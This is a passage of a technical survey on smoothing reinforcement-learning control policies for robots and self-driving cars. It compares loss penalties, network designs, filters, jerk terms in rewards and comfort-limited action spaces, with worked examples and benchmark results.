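In the steering example, $K$ is 10 for the steep policy and 1 for the gentle one. A *global* constraint uses the same $K$ everywhere, so $K$ must be large enough to allow the sharpest reaction the car will need. That also permits twitchy steering on an empty road. A *local* constraint lets $K$ vary between states.

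A method called L2C2 approximates a local constraint by drawing its comparison states from around the path between one state and the next, so the comparison region shrinks when little is changing. In practice it often smoothed too little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found three faults in its implementation:

- L2C2 is supposed to give close comparison states more weight. It measured closeness by the largest of several random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state variable. With 30 variables the largest averages 0.97, so nearly every comparison counted as distant and got almost the minimum weight.
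- Its measure of the difference between two policies' actions had an upper limit, so the gradient vanished when the actions differed most.
- It averaged the penalty over all the data, which spent effort on states where the policy was already smooth.

Their revised version smoothed the policy more strongly on three benchmark tasks while maintaining control performance. They also used it on a real four-legged robot, which walked more smoothly, used less energy and coped with sudden changes in its target speed.

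Other researchers build the limit into the network. *Spectral normalisation* divides a layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any input. If no layer can stretch its input, the whole network can't either, as long as the functions between the layers don't stretch it. *LipsNet* divides the output $f(s)$ of an ordinary network by its own slope and multiplies by a limit $K(s)$, which a second network learns:

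$$\pi(s) = K(s)\, \frac{f(s)}{\lVert \nabla f(s) \rVert + \epsilon}$$

If $f(s)$ is 0.5 with a slope of 10, and $K(s)$ is 2, the command is 0.1 and its slope is about 2. LipsNet has to calculate the slope of $f(s)$ every time the robot acts, which can be a problem on a small onboard computer, while penalties in the loss add computation only during training.

### Loss penalties against network designs

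Christmann and colleagues' 2024 benchmark compared both approaches and two hybrids of their own on eight simulated tasks, with nine policies trained per method on each task. The table gives results for two of the tasks where the methods differed most, a lunar lander and a robot hand turning a cube.

| Method | Hand, return | Hand, oscillation | Lander, return | Lander, oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
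| No smoothing | 5,025 | 1.82 | 170 | 0.62 |
| CAPS (loss) | 4,421 | 1.63 | −117 | 0.22 |
| L2C2 (loss) | 5,190 | 1.64 | 192 | 0.54 |
| Spectral normalisation (network) | 166 | 0.09 | −126 | 0.39 |
| LipsNet (network) | 4,784 | 1.77 | 114 | 0.55 |
| LipsNet + CAPS | 3,923 | 1.58 | −304 | 0.06 |
| LipsNet + L2C2 | 4,913 | 1.57 | −281 | 0.10 |

Spectral normalisation got an excellent oscillation score on the hand because the policy had learned almost nothing. The loss penalties gave moderate smoothing with little loss of performance, while the network designs were less predictable. Christmann and colleagues recommend combining LipsNet with L2C2, which reduced oscillation by 26.8% on average and return by at most 2.8%. That average excludes Ant and the lander, and the combination's return collapsed on the lander. The researchers suspect that the policy got stuck optimising smoothness before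 it had learned to land.

The differences between the methods shrank on a real four-legged robot. Training with randomised physics and sensor noise had already made the ordinary policies smoother, and in two of the three tasks several methods were rougher than those policies. L2C2 and its hybrid did best. When someone lifted the robot or turned it over, ordinary policies tended to send sudden bursts of rapid commands, but with the hybrid the robot stopped moving until it was upright again.

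### ASAP: matching a predicted action

Adding random noise to a state can produce situations that the robot would never encounter. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* proposes a method, ASAP, that uses only recorded transitions. Suppose a car leaves one state and, depending on the wind, arrives in one of two others, where the policy commands 0.3 or −0.1. An extra output of the policy network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next command from the earlier state. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it settles on the average, 0.1. The spatial term then pulls each actual command towards the prediction:

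$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

This is 0.04 in both cases. Training adjusts the predictor with the same squared difference while holding the actual command fixed.

ASAP takes its temporal term from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS. If $d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ is the change in the command at step $t$, the term is

$$L_T = \left\lVert \frac{d_{t+1} - d_t}{\epsilon + \tanh(d_t + d_{t+1})} \right\rVert^2$$

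The numerator is the second-order change, which is zero for a steady ramp such as 0, 0.1, 0.2. The denominator is tiny when a command returns to where it started. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the penalty is 1,600 for the small wobble 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, but only about 1.7 for a jump from nothing to full strength (0, 0, 1). That suits a car that sometimes has to brake hard, but it does little to protect a passenger from unnecessary hard braking.

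On six simulated tasks, ASAP reduced oscillation by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. With PPO on Hopper, oscillation fell by 89.5% and the return dropped from 2,902 to 2,691. On the two-legged walker, oscillation fell by 80.4% and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. In a more realistic simulator, a robot arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. An arm that lifted cubes oscillated 60% less at almost the same average return, but its results varied twice as much between training runs. This was probably because the penalty restricted exploration and some runs never learned the task properly. The paper does not test ASAP on hardware.

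### Smoothing the critic instead

A smoothness penalty on the policy can conflict with the critic. If the critic's slope keeps reversing between neighbouring states, training pushes the policy towards jumpy actions while the penalty pushes it back. PAVE, the method that Lee and colleagues used in the experiments on flat value estimates described earlier, adds three penalties to the critic's loss:

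$$L_1 = \lVert \nabla_a Q(s+\epsilon, a) - \nabla_a Q(s,a) \rVert^2$$

$$L_2 = \lVert \nabla_a Q(s_{t+1}, a_t) - \nabla_a Q(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

$$L_3 = \max\left(0,\; v^\top \nabla^2_{aa} Q(s,a)\, v + \delta\right)$$

The first two terms resemble the spatial and temporal terms of CAPS but apply to the critic's slope. The third penalises a critic whose curvature in a random direction $v$ is weaker than a minimum set by $\delta$ (Lee and colleagues used 1).

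The earlier formula $Q = C + sa - \tfrac{1}{2}ka^2$ shows why the third penalty, $L_3$, is necessary. The slope of $Q$ is $s - ka$, so moving the car by 2 cm changes the slope by 0.02 whatever the curvature $k$ is. $L_1$ is therefore 0.0004 for both a flat peak with $k = 0.1$ and a sharp one with $k = 1$, while $L_3$ is 0.9 for the flat peak and 0 for the sharp one. Without $L_3$, training could lower the other two penalties by making the critic flat everywhere, and the policy could become even more sensitive.

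With TD3, PAVE reduced oscillation on all six tasks. The return held up or improved on five and fell on Reacher, from −3.55 to −4.02. The share of visited states where the critic had a proper peak rose to at least 64% on the five tasks where ordinary critics did badly. The results with SAC were more mixed. On Hopper, PAVE cut the oscillation score from 0.77 to 0.56 with no loss of return. ASAP cut it further, to 0.40, but its return fell from 3,481 to 3,077. PAVE ran 21% to 30% fewer training steps per second on the two tasks timed. Lee and colleagues did not test it on hardware.

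*POISE* (2026) replaces the slope and curvature penalties with a single penalty that approximates the return lost by keeping the previous best action in the new state. If the car moves from 1 cm right of its line to 1 cm left, keeping the old command loses 0.002 of return with the flat peak and 0.0002 with the sharp one. On six tasks with TD3, the penalty lowered the oscillation score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for the best competing method. The return rose by 14% on Ant, fell by 11% on Hopper and did not clearly change on the other four.

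### CATS: one penalty, phased in

Most of these methods use several penalties, and someone has to balance them. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the temporal one and increase its weight steadily during training. The policy's loss in their method, CATS, is

$$L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{n}{N}\,\lambda\, \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

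where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss, $n$ is the number of training steps so far and $N$ is the planned total. (For a policy that acts at random, the penalty uses its average action.)

Researchers had assumed that a temporal penalty does nothing about sensor noise, because it only compares states that actually follow each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that it has a spatial effect too. Suppose two states, $u$ and $v$, are equally likely to have led to the same next state. The policy commands 0.3 in $u$, −0.1 in $v$ and 0 in the next state. The average temporal penalty is $(0.3^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.05$. Now draw two earlier states at random from $u$ and $v$. Half the time they differ, so the average squared difference between their commands is $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. The proof shows that this second number, $L_S$, can never exceed twice the first:

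$$L_S \le 2L_T$$

Pulling both commands towards the same next command also pulls them towards each other. The gap $L_T - \tfrac{1}{2}L_S$ is exactly the squared distance between the average earlier command and the next one. Here that is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, which matches $0.05 - 0.04$.

The theorem covers states that can lead to the same next state, but it doesn't prove that neighbouring states can. A sensor error makes the car appear to be in a neighbouring state. Ahn and colleagues tested this case by adding noise to the policies' inputs. CATS was about as insensitive to the noise as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except on the lunar lander with SAC.

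On five tasks with PPO and SAC, CATS reduced oscillation by 63.2% on average, and its mean return was at least as high as the ordinary policy's in all ten combinations of task and algorithm. But Ahn and colleagues chose the smoothest setting that kept the return above a statistical threshold, so the selection itself helped keep the return high. They tuned one competing method in the same way but ran the other four with settings from earlier work. ASAP, PAVE and CATS all come from Kyung Hee University, so the comparisons between them aren't independent.

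The gradual increase seems to matter a good deal. These are the results for Ant with SAC:

| Temporal penalty | Return | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Half strength throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Full strength throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from zero to full strength | 4,251 | 0.56 |

A constant half-strength penalty has the same average weight as the rising one and gives nearly the same smoothness, but its return is about a quarter lower. This fits Christmann and colleagues' suspicion that the lander's policy needs to learn the task before it learns to do it smoothly.

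Ahn and colleagues also ran policies on a real robot arm without first training them with the randomised physics that engineers often use to prepare a policy for hardware. The arm had to either hold its gripper near a target for one second or place a cube within 5 cm of a mark.

| Method | Held within 5 cm | Held within 10 cm | Cube placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
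| CAPS | 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

The ordinary policy shook too much to stay near the target. Both penalties cut its oscillation score on the holding task by at least 98%, but even CATS missed the 5 cm standard in 30 of 36 attempts. All three methods had met that standard in at least 88% of attempts in simulation.

### When the right reaction is a sharp one

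The main objection to smoothness penalties is that they also weaken reactions that have to be sudden. Several results above support this objection, including the drone's poorer tracking and the lower returns on Hopper. *DAMPER* (2026) proposes another penalty method. The method reduced oscillation in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm tested, but the paper reports a clear trade-off with return in several of the walking and running tasks.

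*Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts CAPS to 1/18-scale cars that steer from a camera. Its spatial term compares the action for a camera image with the action for an altered copy, instead of adding noise to a few measurements. Some copies differ in brightness, contrast, blur or speckling. Others are rotated, shifted or rescaled to imitate what the car might see a moment later.

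In simulation, the penalty raised the share of completed runs from 59% to 87% and cut the average lap from 18.1 to 13.3 seconds. The cars that still failed tended to do so in sharp bends, where they didn't slow down or turn quickly enough. Cao and colleagues then multiplied the penalty by

$$\lambda_{IR} = \sqrt{\text{speed} \times \text{reward}}$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A car that is going fast and earning a high reward gets the full penalty. If the reward drops to 0.1 at the same speed, the penalty falls to 32% of its full strength, and the car can change course more freely. Completed runs rose to 95%, and the steering stayed just as smooth. On a real track, the ordinary policy finished 7 of 15 runs, the policy with a fixed penalty finished 9, and the one with the adjustable penalty finished 11.

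A fixed, heavy smoothness penalty can hurt performance, but smoothing can improve it when the policy's roughness was causing failures. The adjustable penalty would be riskier with a reward model fitted to rankings. If the model wrongly gave a high reward just before a sharp bend, the penalty would be strongest where the car needed to turn.

The ablations complicate the case for CATS. The temporal term alone raised completion only from 59% to 65%, while the spatial term alone raised it to 84%, and nearly all of that gain came from rotating, shifting and rescaling the images. Ahn and colleagues' simulated tasks used short lists of measurements as inputs, so a temporal penalty may not be enough for a car that drives from camera images.

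Average return is also a weak test of how a policy handles rare emergencies. If a child runs into the road once in 10,000 training drives, a policy that brakes too gently loses very little average return unless the collision penalty is very large.

### A plain filter

A *low-pass filter* between the policy and the motors is a much simpler way to smooth commands. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), which trains controllers to balance skid-steer loaders, recommends this one:

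$$a_{\text{filt},t} = \beta\, a_{\text{filt},t-1} + (1-\beta)\, a_t$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, commands that alternate between +1 and −1 shrink to about ±0.11. But when the policy switches to full braking, the brakes get 20% of that command at the first step, 67% by the fifth and 89% by the tenth. At ten commands a second, this effectively delays braking by 0.4 seconds and adds about 11 metres to an emergency stop from 30 m/s. A policy trained with a smoothness penalty doesn't have this built-in delay, so it can brake fully at the next step if the state has changed enough.

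A faster filter delays commands less. The filter in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* delays slow changes by about 0.07 seconds, and it made a lightly penalised flight controller roughly as smooth as another version of the same method.

Mysore and colleagues warned against adding a filter after training, because the policy was trained on a system that responds immediately to its actions. In their toy problem, two kinds of filter caused overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with a filter can also fail if the policy's input doesn't include the filter's memory, since the same observed state and action can then lead to different results.

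Later work has had more success using filters during training. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) moves a pole-balancing policy from simulation to a real cart and describes its filter as critical for protecting the equipment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot trained without a filter still learned to jump, but it jittered and earned a lower return. The paper points out that a filter smooths only the commands, so the robot's body can still oscillate.

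### Which gentleness people want

All of these experiments used hand-written rewards, and none asked passengers to judge the ride. The penalties should also help with a reward model fitted to rankings, because the small gains from following minor fluctuations in the reward would not offset the penalty. But the penalties don't use any information the rankings contain about smoothness.

What counts as gentle depends on the formula the engineer chooses. Suppose a car increases its braking from zero to full strength, either in one step or in ten equal steps. CAPS's temporal term adds up to 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the gradual version. The squared term in CATS adds up to 1 for the sudden version and 0.1 for the gradual one. Unless the engineer rescales the actions, both formulas also penalise a 0.1 change in steering as much as a 0.1 change in braking, although passengers may mind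 one far more than the other.

Raising $\lambda$ penalises every command change more heavily, but the policy can't learn from this that passengers like one braking pattern at a stop sign and another elsewhere. For a fixed braking time, the squared penalty is lowest when the braking builds up by the same amount at each step, so it favours steady braking over the chauffeur's pattern that more passengers preferred in Horn and colleagues' study.

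## Putting smoothness into the reward or the available actions

The penalties in the last section change the policy's training loss but not the reward. Two other remedies change the problem that the policy is trained to solve. An engineer can reduce the reward for rough motion, so that training balances smoothness against progress and safety, or remove rough commands from the available actions.

### Jerk and action-change terms

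A smoothness term in the reward affects decisions well before any jerky motion, because it counts towards the return. A policy can learn to ease off long before a red light if braking later would incur a larger penalty. As before, this works only if the policy's input includes the previous action or the current acceleration. Many driving rewards have no jerk term. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists four works with a jerk penalty and 13 with a speed penalty.

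Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, train simulated cars in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. Their comfort term counts how many limits a car exceeds at each step:

$$-\alpha\left(\mathbb{1}_{|a_{\text{lon}}|>3} + \mathbb{1}_{|a_{\text{lat}}|>3} + \mathbb{1}_{|j_{\text{lon}}|>5 \text{ or } |j_{\text{lat}}|>5}\right)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first two conditions concern forward and sideways acceleration, and the third concerns jerk. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same limits with a smaller range of weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) penalises only accelerations above 3 m/s². Its policy chooses an acceleration of 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 or ±4 m/s² ten times a second, so it could alternate between +2.67 and −2.67 m/s² at every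 step, a jerk of 53 m/s³, without any comfort penalty.

Other terms grow with the jerk. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a comfort mode that subtracts the squared jerk and puts less weight on speed. Kumar and colleagues, whose policies produced less jerk than human drivers, take a fourth root instead:

$$-\left(\frac{|j|}{j_{\max}}\right)^{1/4}$$

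Here $j_{\max}$ is the jerk produced by going from the hardest braking to the hardest acceleration in one step. As with penalties in the policy loss, the shape of the formula matters. In the earlier example, a car builds up its braking in either one step or ten. If full braking is 4 m/s² and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the jerk is 40 m/s³ once in the first case and 4 m/s³ ten times in the second. In this example, $j_{\max}$ is 60 m/s³.

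| Penalty on | One step | Ten steps | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk above 5 m/s³ | 1 | 0 | Gradual |
| Squared jerk | 1,600 | 160 | Gradual |
| Size of the jerk | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Fourth root | 0.90 | 5.08 | Sudden |

The fourth root penalises the sudden version less, because a small jerk receives more than half the penalty of one ten times larger. But it also discourages needless changes, which probably helps explain why the policies were smooth anyway.

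All four penalties ignore the sign of the jerk, so ten steps that alternate between +4 and −4 m/s³ receive the same penalty as the steady build-up. A term that counts reversals can distinguish the two patterns. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes two action-change terms in the reward of GT Sophy, a racing agent. One penalises the size of each change in steering angle, and the other frequent changes of steering direction.

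### What the weight decides

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 40 metres from a stop line, with five seconds left in the simulation. It earns one point per metre and loses $w$ times the squared jerk at each 0.1-second step. It could hold its speed for three seconds and then brake at 5 m/s², stopping at the line. Or it could brake at 2 m/s² for all five seconds and stop 15 metres short. The squared jerks add up to 5,000 for late braking and 800 for early braking.

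| Weight $w$ | Return, braking late | Return, stopping short | Best distance from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 35.0 | 24.2 | 33 m |
| 0.005 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 m |
| 0.01 | −10.0 | 17.0 | 3.3 m |

The preference switches at a weight of about 0.0036. The last column shows a car that starts from rest, accelerates at $a$ for 2.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard for 2.5 seconds. It travels $6.25a$ metres and its squared jerks add up to $600a^2$, so the best $a$ is about $0.0052/w$. At a weight of 0.1, the car travels 33 centimetres with the best $a$.

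With a penalty on the size of the jerk instead of its square, the return is $a(6.25 - 40w)$, so any weight $w$ above 0.16 makes standing still the best policy. A penalty that applies only to jerk above a limit avoids this, because gentle driving incurs no penalty.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, warn that giving progress the lowest weight risks producing a policy that never moves. They scale each reward term to a range of one and give progress a weight of 1, speed and lane keeping 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. The comfort term averages acceleration, steering rate and jerk, each as a share of its maximum. At ten steps a second the maximum jerk is 80 m/s³, so a jerk of 8 m/s³ lowers the reward by about 0.002, while a step at full speed adds 1. The car will move, but the jerk term can do little more than decide between actions whose other rewards are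 nearly equal. The evaluation covered collisions and progress but not jerk.

Rowe and colleagues use much stricter weights. In the setting they use after training, exceeding one comfort limit for one step subtracts 0.05, which cancels the reward for keeping moving over an entire 20-second drive. Setting off can still increase the total reward, because reaching the goal adds 1.

Some planners are less sensitive to these choices. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), varying the weights on progress, comfort and distance had a minor effect on the benchmark score, while removing terms lowered it noticeably. That planner chooses among 128 candidate plans for its own car, so changing a weight may often not change which plan it selects.

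The weight on a jerk penalty is harder to choose when the reward model is fitted to rankings. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so standing still might already earn a positive reward at every step. The size of the learned returns also depends on how consistent the judges were. A jerk weight that suited one reward model could therefore be far too large for another.

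One way around this is to choose the weights after training. Rowe et al. and Sisask et al. draw random weights for each simulated car and give them to the policy as inputs. The policy learns a range of driving styles, and an engineer can later select one without retraining the policy. In principle, passengers could compare rides at several settings.

### Fitting the weight to people

Human driving also provides evidence about the weight. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used this evidence to tune a planner for a Volkswagen prototype. In each cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate plans and scores them on 12 features. Seven describe the car's motion, including acceleration and jerk, and the other five include distance from the lane centre and from kerbs.

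The researchers recorded people driving the car on roads without moving traffic. For each cycle, they found the candidates closest to what the person did and treated them as the person's choice. They fitted the weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where each weight sets the penalty on its feature. Training raises a feature's weight when the model's plans contain more of that feature than the human drives do. For example, if the model's average jerk total is 5 and the human's is 2, the weight on jerk goes up.

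On test roads, the researchers measured how far the planner's chosen plan was from the human drive. Starting from random weights, fitting reduced the average distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones. Starting from weights that an expert had tuned by hand, it still reduced the distance by 22% and 4%. This is good evidence that fitting can replace tedious hand-tuning. But the distance measured differences in position and heading, so the study doesn't establish that the ride felt as smooth as a person's.

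In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) fitted reward weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in small electric vehicles. Acceleration was one of the features. Only progress had a positive reward, to keep the vehicles from satisfying the other features by standing still. The drivers were nearly always cruising, so the researchers took a quarter of their samples from speeds below 0.6 m/s. Otherwise the fit would have had no evidence about how much to penalize standing still.

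For drivers left out of the fit, the model ranked the person's actual choice at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance. Morales and Ferreri still changed several of the weights afterwards, because fitting to single moments misses problems that build up over a run, such as spinning in place. The drivers also alternated between a close and a wide formation, while the planner settled on a distance in between. A comfort weight could go wrong in the same way if people brake differently at stop signs and in traffic.

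Rankings can also supply the weight on smoothness, but judges need to see pairs that differ in smoothness and little else. If the rougher drive is also slower in every pair, people could be choosing the other drive only because it is faster. Suppose two drives both take 30 seconds, with mean jerks of 1 and 3 m/s³, and people choose the smoother one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the returns then differ by 2, so each extra 1 m/s³ lowers the return by 1. If people are equally split between the smoother drive and a 26-second drive with a mean jerk of 3 m/s³, saving four seconds raises the return by 2, or 0.5 per second.

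Human drives are unlikely to include pairs that differ only in smoothness, but an engineer can make them by replaying one drive with its commands smoothed or roughened. People should probably judge these pairs from inside a car or a moving simulator, since a video may not show the difference.

### Jitter in robot models tuned by reinforcement learning

In *SmoothVLA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a jerk term to smooth robot arm movements. They study *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's movements. Developers usually train these models to copy demonstrations and may then improve them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

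According to the paper, this second stage makes the movements rougher because exploration is random and a reward for success alone doesn't favor a direct path over a shaky one. In one example, a model tuned by reinforcement learning took detours on the way to a soup can and jittered around it before grasping it. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the gripper's average jerk rose only 7%, from 0.374 m/s³ after copying to 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning. However, an average over a whole movement can hide a burst of jitter near the object.

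Their reward for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = I_{\text{success}}\left(1 - \lambda \cdot \text{average jerk}\right)$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. A successful attempt with an average jerk of 0.4 earns 0.92. A failed attempt earns 0 however smooth it is, so the robot can't do better by standing still unless the average jerk of a success exceeds 5.

The training algorithm magnifies reward differences as small as 0.01 or 0.02. It runs a group of attempts at the same instruction, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Four successes with average jerks of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50 earn 0.94, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90. After rescaling, these become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, which pushes the robot strongly towards the smoothest attempt. If the last attempt fails instead, the three successes get 0.61, 0.59 and 0.54, and the push is almost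 entirely towards success. The robot therefore learns mainly to complete the task at first, and learns to do it smoothly only once it succeeds reliably.

Li and colleagues report movements 13.8% smoother than those from standard reinforcement learning and 4.5% smoother than those from copying. (These percentages imply average jerks of 0.347 and 0.357, which don't quite match the averages above.) With altered instructions, lighting, backgrounds and object layouts, the average success rate rose from 39.2% to 46.2%. Replacing the jerk term with random noise made performance slightly worse than using the success reward alone, so the gain didn't come simply from varying the reward. All the tests were in simulation.

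### Policies that command jerk

The set of actions available to a policy can make its driving rough. The smallest non-zero steering angle available to Sisask and colleagues' policy is 2 degrees. At 50 km/h, in a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, that angle produces a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². If the wheels turn within one 0.1-second step, the jerk is 25 m/s³. On a bend that needs 1 degree of steering, the policy can do little except alternate between 0 and 2 degrees.

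Rowe and colleagues' policy commands jerk instead. It picks a forward jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ and a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³, for 12 combinations. The simulator adds up the jerks to get accelerations, and uses those to update the speed and steering. Acceleration can no longer jump, since a jerk of 4 m/s³ changes it by only 0.4 m/s² in a tenth of a second. The car can reach a braking rate of 4 m/s² in about 0.27 seconds, but needs a full second to reach the same forward acceleration. Only the −15 command exceeds the jerk limit in the comfort term, so the policy can still brake hard but is penalized for it.

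Commanding jerk makes learning harder, because a single command barely changes the car's path and its effect takes several steps to appear. In simulations by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 97.68% of cars reached their goal when the policy commanded jerk, against 98.74% when it commanded acceleration and steering. Jerk commands didn't guarantee comfort either, because some of the jerks the policy could choose were beyond the limits of aggressive human driving.

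### Comfort by Construction, step by step

*Comfort by Construction* takes an intermediate approach. The policy commands acceleration and steering rate, but at every step the simulator calculates which commands are comfortable and limits the policy to those. One example is a car going straight at 30 m/s, with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.7 metres and a sideways jerk limit of 2 m/s³.

1. Turn the jerk limit into a range for the next sideways acceleration. Over 0.1 seconds it can change by 0.2 m/s², so it has to stay between −0.2 and 0.2.
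2. Turn that range into steering angles. Sideways acceleration depends on the current speed $v_t$, the next speed $v_{t+1}$ and the angle $\delta$ of the front wheels:

$$a_{\text{lat}} = \frac{v_t\, v_{t+1} \tan\delta}{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \arctan\left(\frac{L\, a_{\text{lat}}}{v_t\, v_{t+1}}\right)$$

At a steady 30 m/s the wheels can turn 0.034 degrees either way. At 5 m/s they can turn 1.2 degrees, 36 times as far.

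3. Subtract the current angle and divide by the time step to get the allowed steering rates.
4. Allow for changes of speed, since $v_{t+1}$ depends on how hard the car brakes. The method tries 17 steering rates, finds the accelerations that are comfortable with each, and keeps the largest rectangle of combinations that are all allowed.
5. Spread the policy's 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates over that rectangle. The middle action repeats the previous command whenever that is still allowed.

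The policy also receives the previous command and the edges of the rectangle as inputs.

A simpler version, the *clipped* baseline, keeps a fixed list of commands and moves any forbidden one to the nearest edge of the rectangle. At high speed, most of the 13 steering rates end up at one edge or the other, so the policy loses fine control. A third version chooses jerk commands from a fixed list that stays within the limits. The table gives results under the limits of aggressive human driving.

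| Action space | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk commands, limited | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |

The adaptive version is slightly better overall than the other two limited versions, but under tighter comfort limits it collided slightly more often than the clipped version (2.27% against 2.12%). The larger benefit is in comfort. Violations are below 0.01% according to the paper's conclusion, but only below 1% according to its abstract. The rest occur when, for example, the steering reaches its mechanical limit.

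A policy can stay within the limits and still drive aggressively. The adaptive policy spent about 74% of its steps in the aggressive range of forward acceleration and roughly half in the aggressive ranges of jerk. Its reward covered little beyond collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal, so it did not encourage driving more gently than the limits required. The policy could also chatter within the limits, because a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ still lets the sideways acceleration change by 0.2 m/s² at every step, in alternating directions.

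### When the car has to brake hard

A hard comfort limit could forbid the manoeuvre that would prevent a crash. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reply that the limits are adjustable, and that the aggressive setting allows the full range of motion a human driver would use. They add that the limits rarely have much effect and reduce goal completion by less than two percentage points.

The first point is reasonable. The second is less convincing because collisions more than tripled, although the unrealistic swerves described earlier probably account for part of the difference. The paper also acknowledges that its limits are well below what a car can physically do, so they can rule out a hard stop that would have prevented a crash.

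A penalty leaves the violent stop available, but the policy can then give up some safety for comfort. With Rowe and colleagues' weights, 1.5 seconds of hard braking lowers the reward by about 0.30. A collision at 15 m/s lowers it by 4.5 and also loses the bonus of 1 for reaching the goal. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, braking hard raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 5 percentage points. Most passengers would want the car to brake hard for a much smaller risk.

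The policy cannot exceed a hard limit to make faster progress, even if the reward model is wrong. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore recommend using hard limits to rule out unacceptable motion and a reward to shape the driving style within those limits.

A separate emergency rule can handle the remaining cases. Kumar and colleagues' controller calculates a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and overrides the policy, braking at 4 m/s², if the gap is smaller. At 15 m/s behind a stationary car, the rule takes over at about 51 metres. If the car was accelerating at the policy's maximum of 2 m/s² just before, the switch to braking causes a jerk of 150 m/s³, about 18 times nuPlan's limit.

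## Judging and optimising whole trajectories

A policy with jerk penalties and comfort limits still chooses one command at a time. Many driving systems instead choose a plan several seconds long, so they can compare a smooth manoeuvre with a rough one before the car starts either. Engineers call these methods trajectory-level, but they also use the term for two weaker properties.

### Label, score and choice

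A method can use trajectory-level labels, scores or choices. A trajectory-level *label* is a person's judgement of a whole drive. A trajectory-level *score* is a number that a model computes from the whole drive at once, rather than by adding up separate numbers for each moment. A trajectory-level *choice* is the selection of a plan rather than a single command.

In T-REX, only the ranking applies to whole trajectories. The network scores one state at a time, and the trained policy picks one action at a time. Preference Transformer and similar models also use the sequence for scoring, but the policy still picks one action at a time.

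A model that takes the sequence as input can distinguish the two earlier drives, which contained the same speeds and commands in a different order. A planner choosing between them could then pick the one with fewer reversals.

### DriveIRL: generate, filter, score

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early planner of this kind from the self-driving car company Motional. The planner, DriveIRL, repeats four steps:

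1. Generate about 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route. Each has a constant acceleration, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s².
2. Discard the unsafe ones. The filter assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes, while every other vehicle brakes hard. If the gap ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, the candidate goes.
3. Score each remaining candidate with a small neural network.
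4. Follow the start of the best one, then plan again.

The network's inputs include the peak jerk along the candidate. Another input joins the candidate to the car's actual motion over the previous second.

The scores come from human driving, in a dataset of about 556 hours recorded in Las Vegas. Like Rosbach and colleagues, the researchers treat the candidate $\tau^*$ closest to the human drive as the driver's choice:

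$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^*)}}{\sum_\tau e^{r(\tau)}}$$

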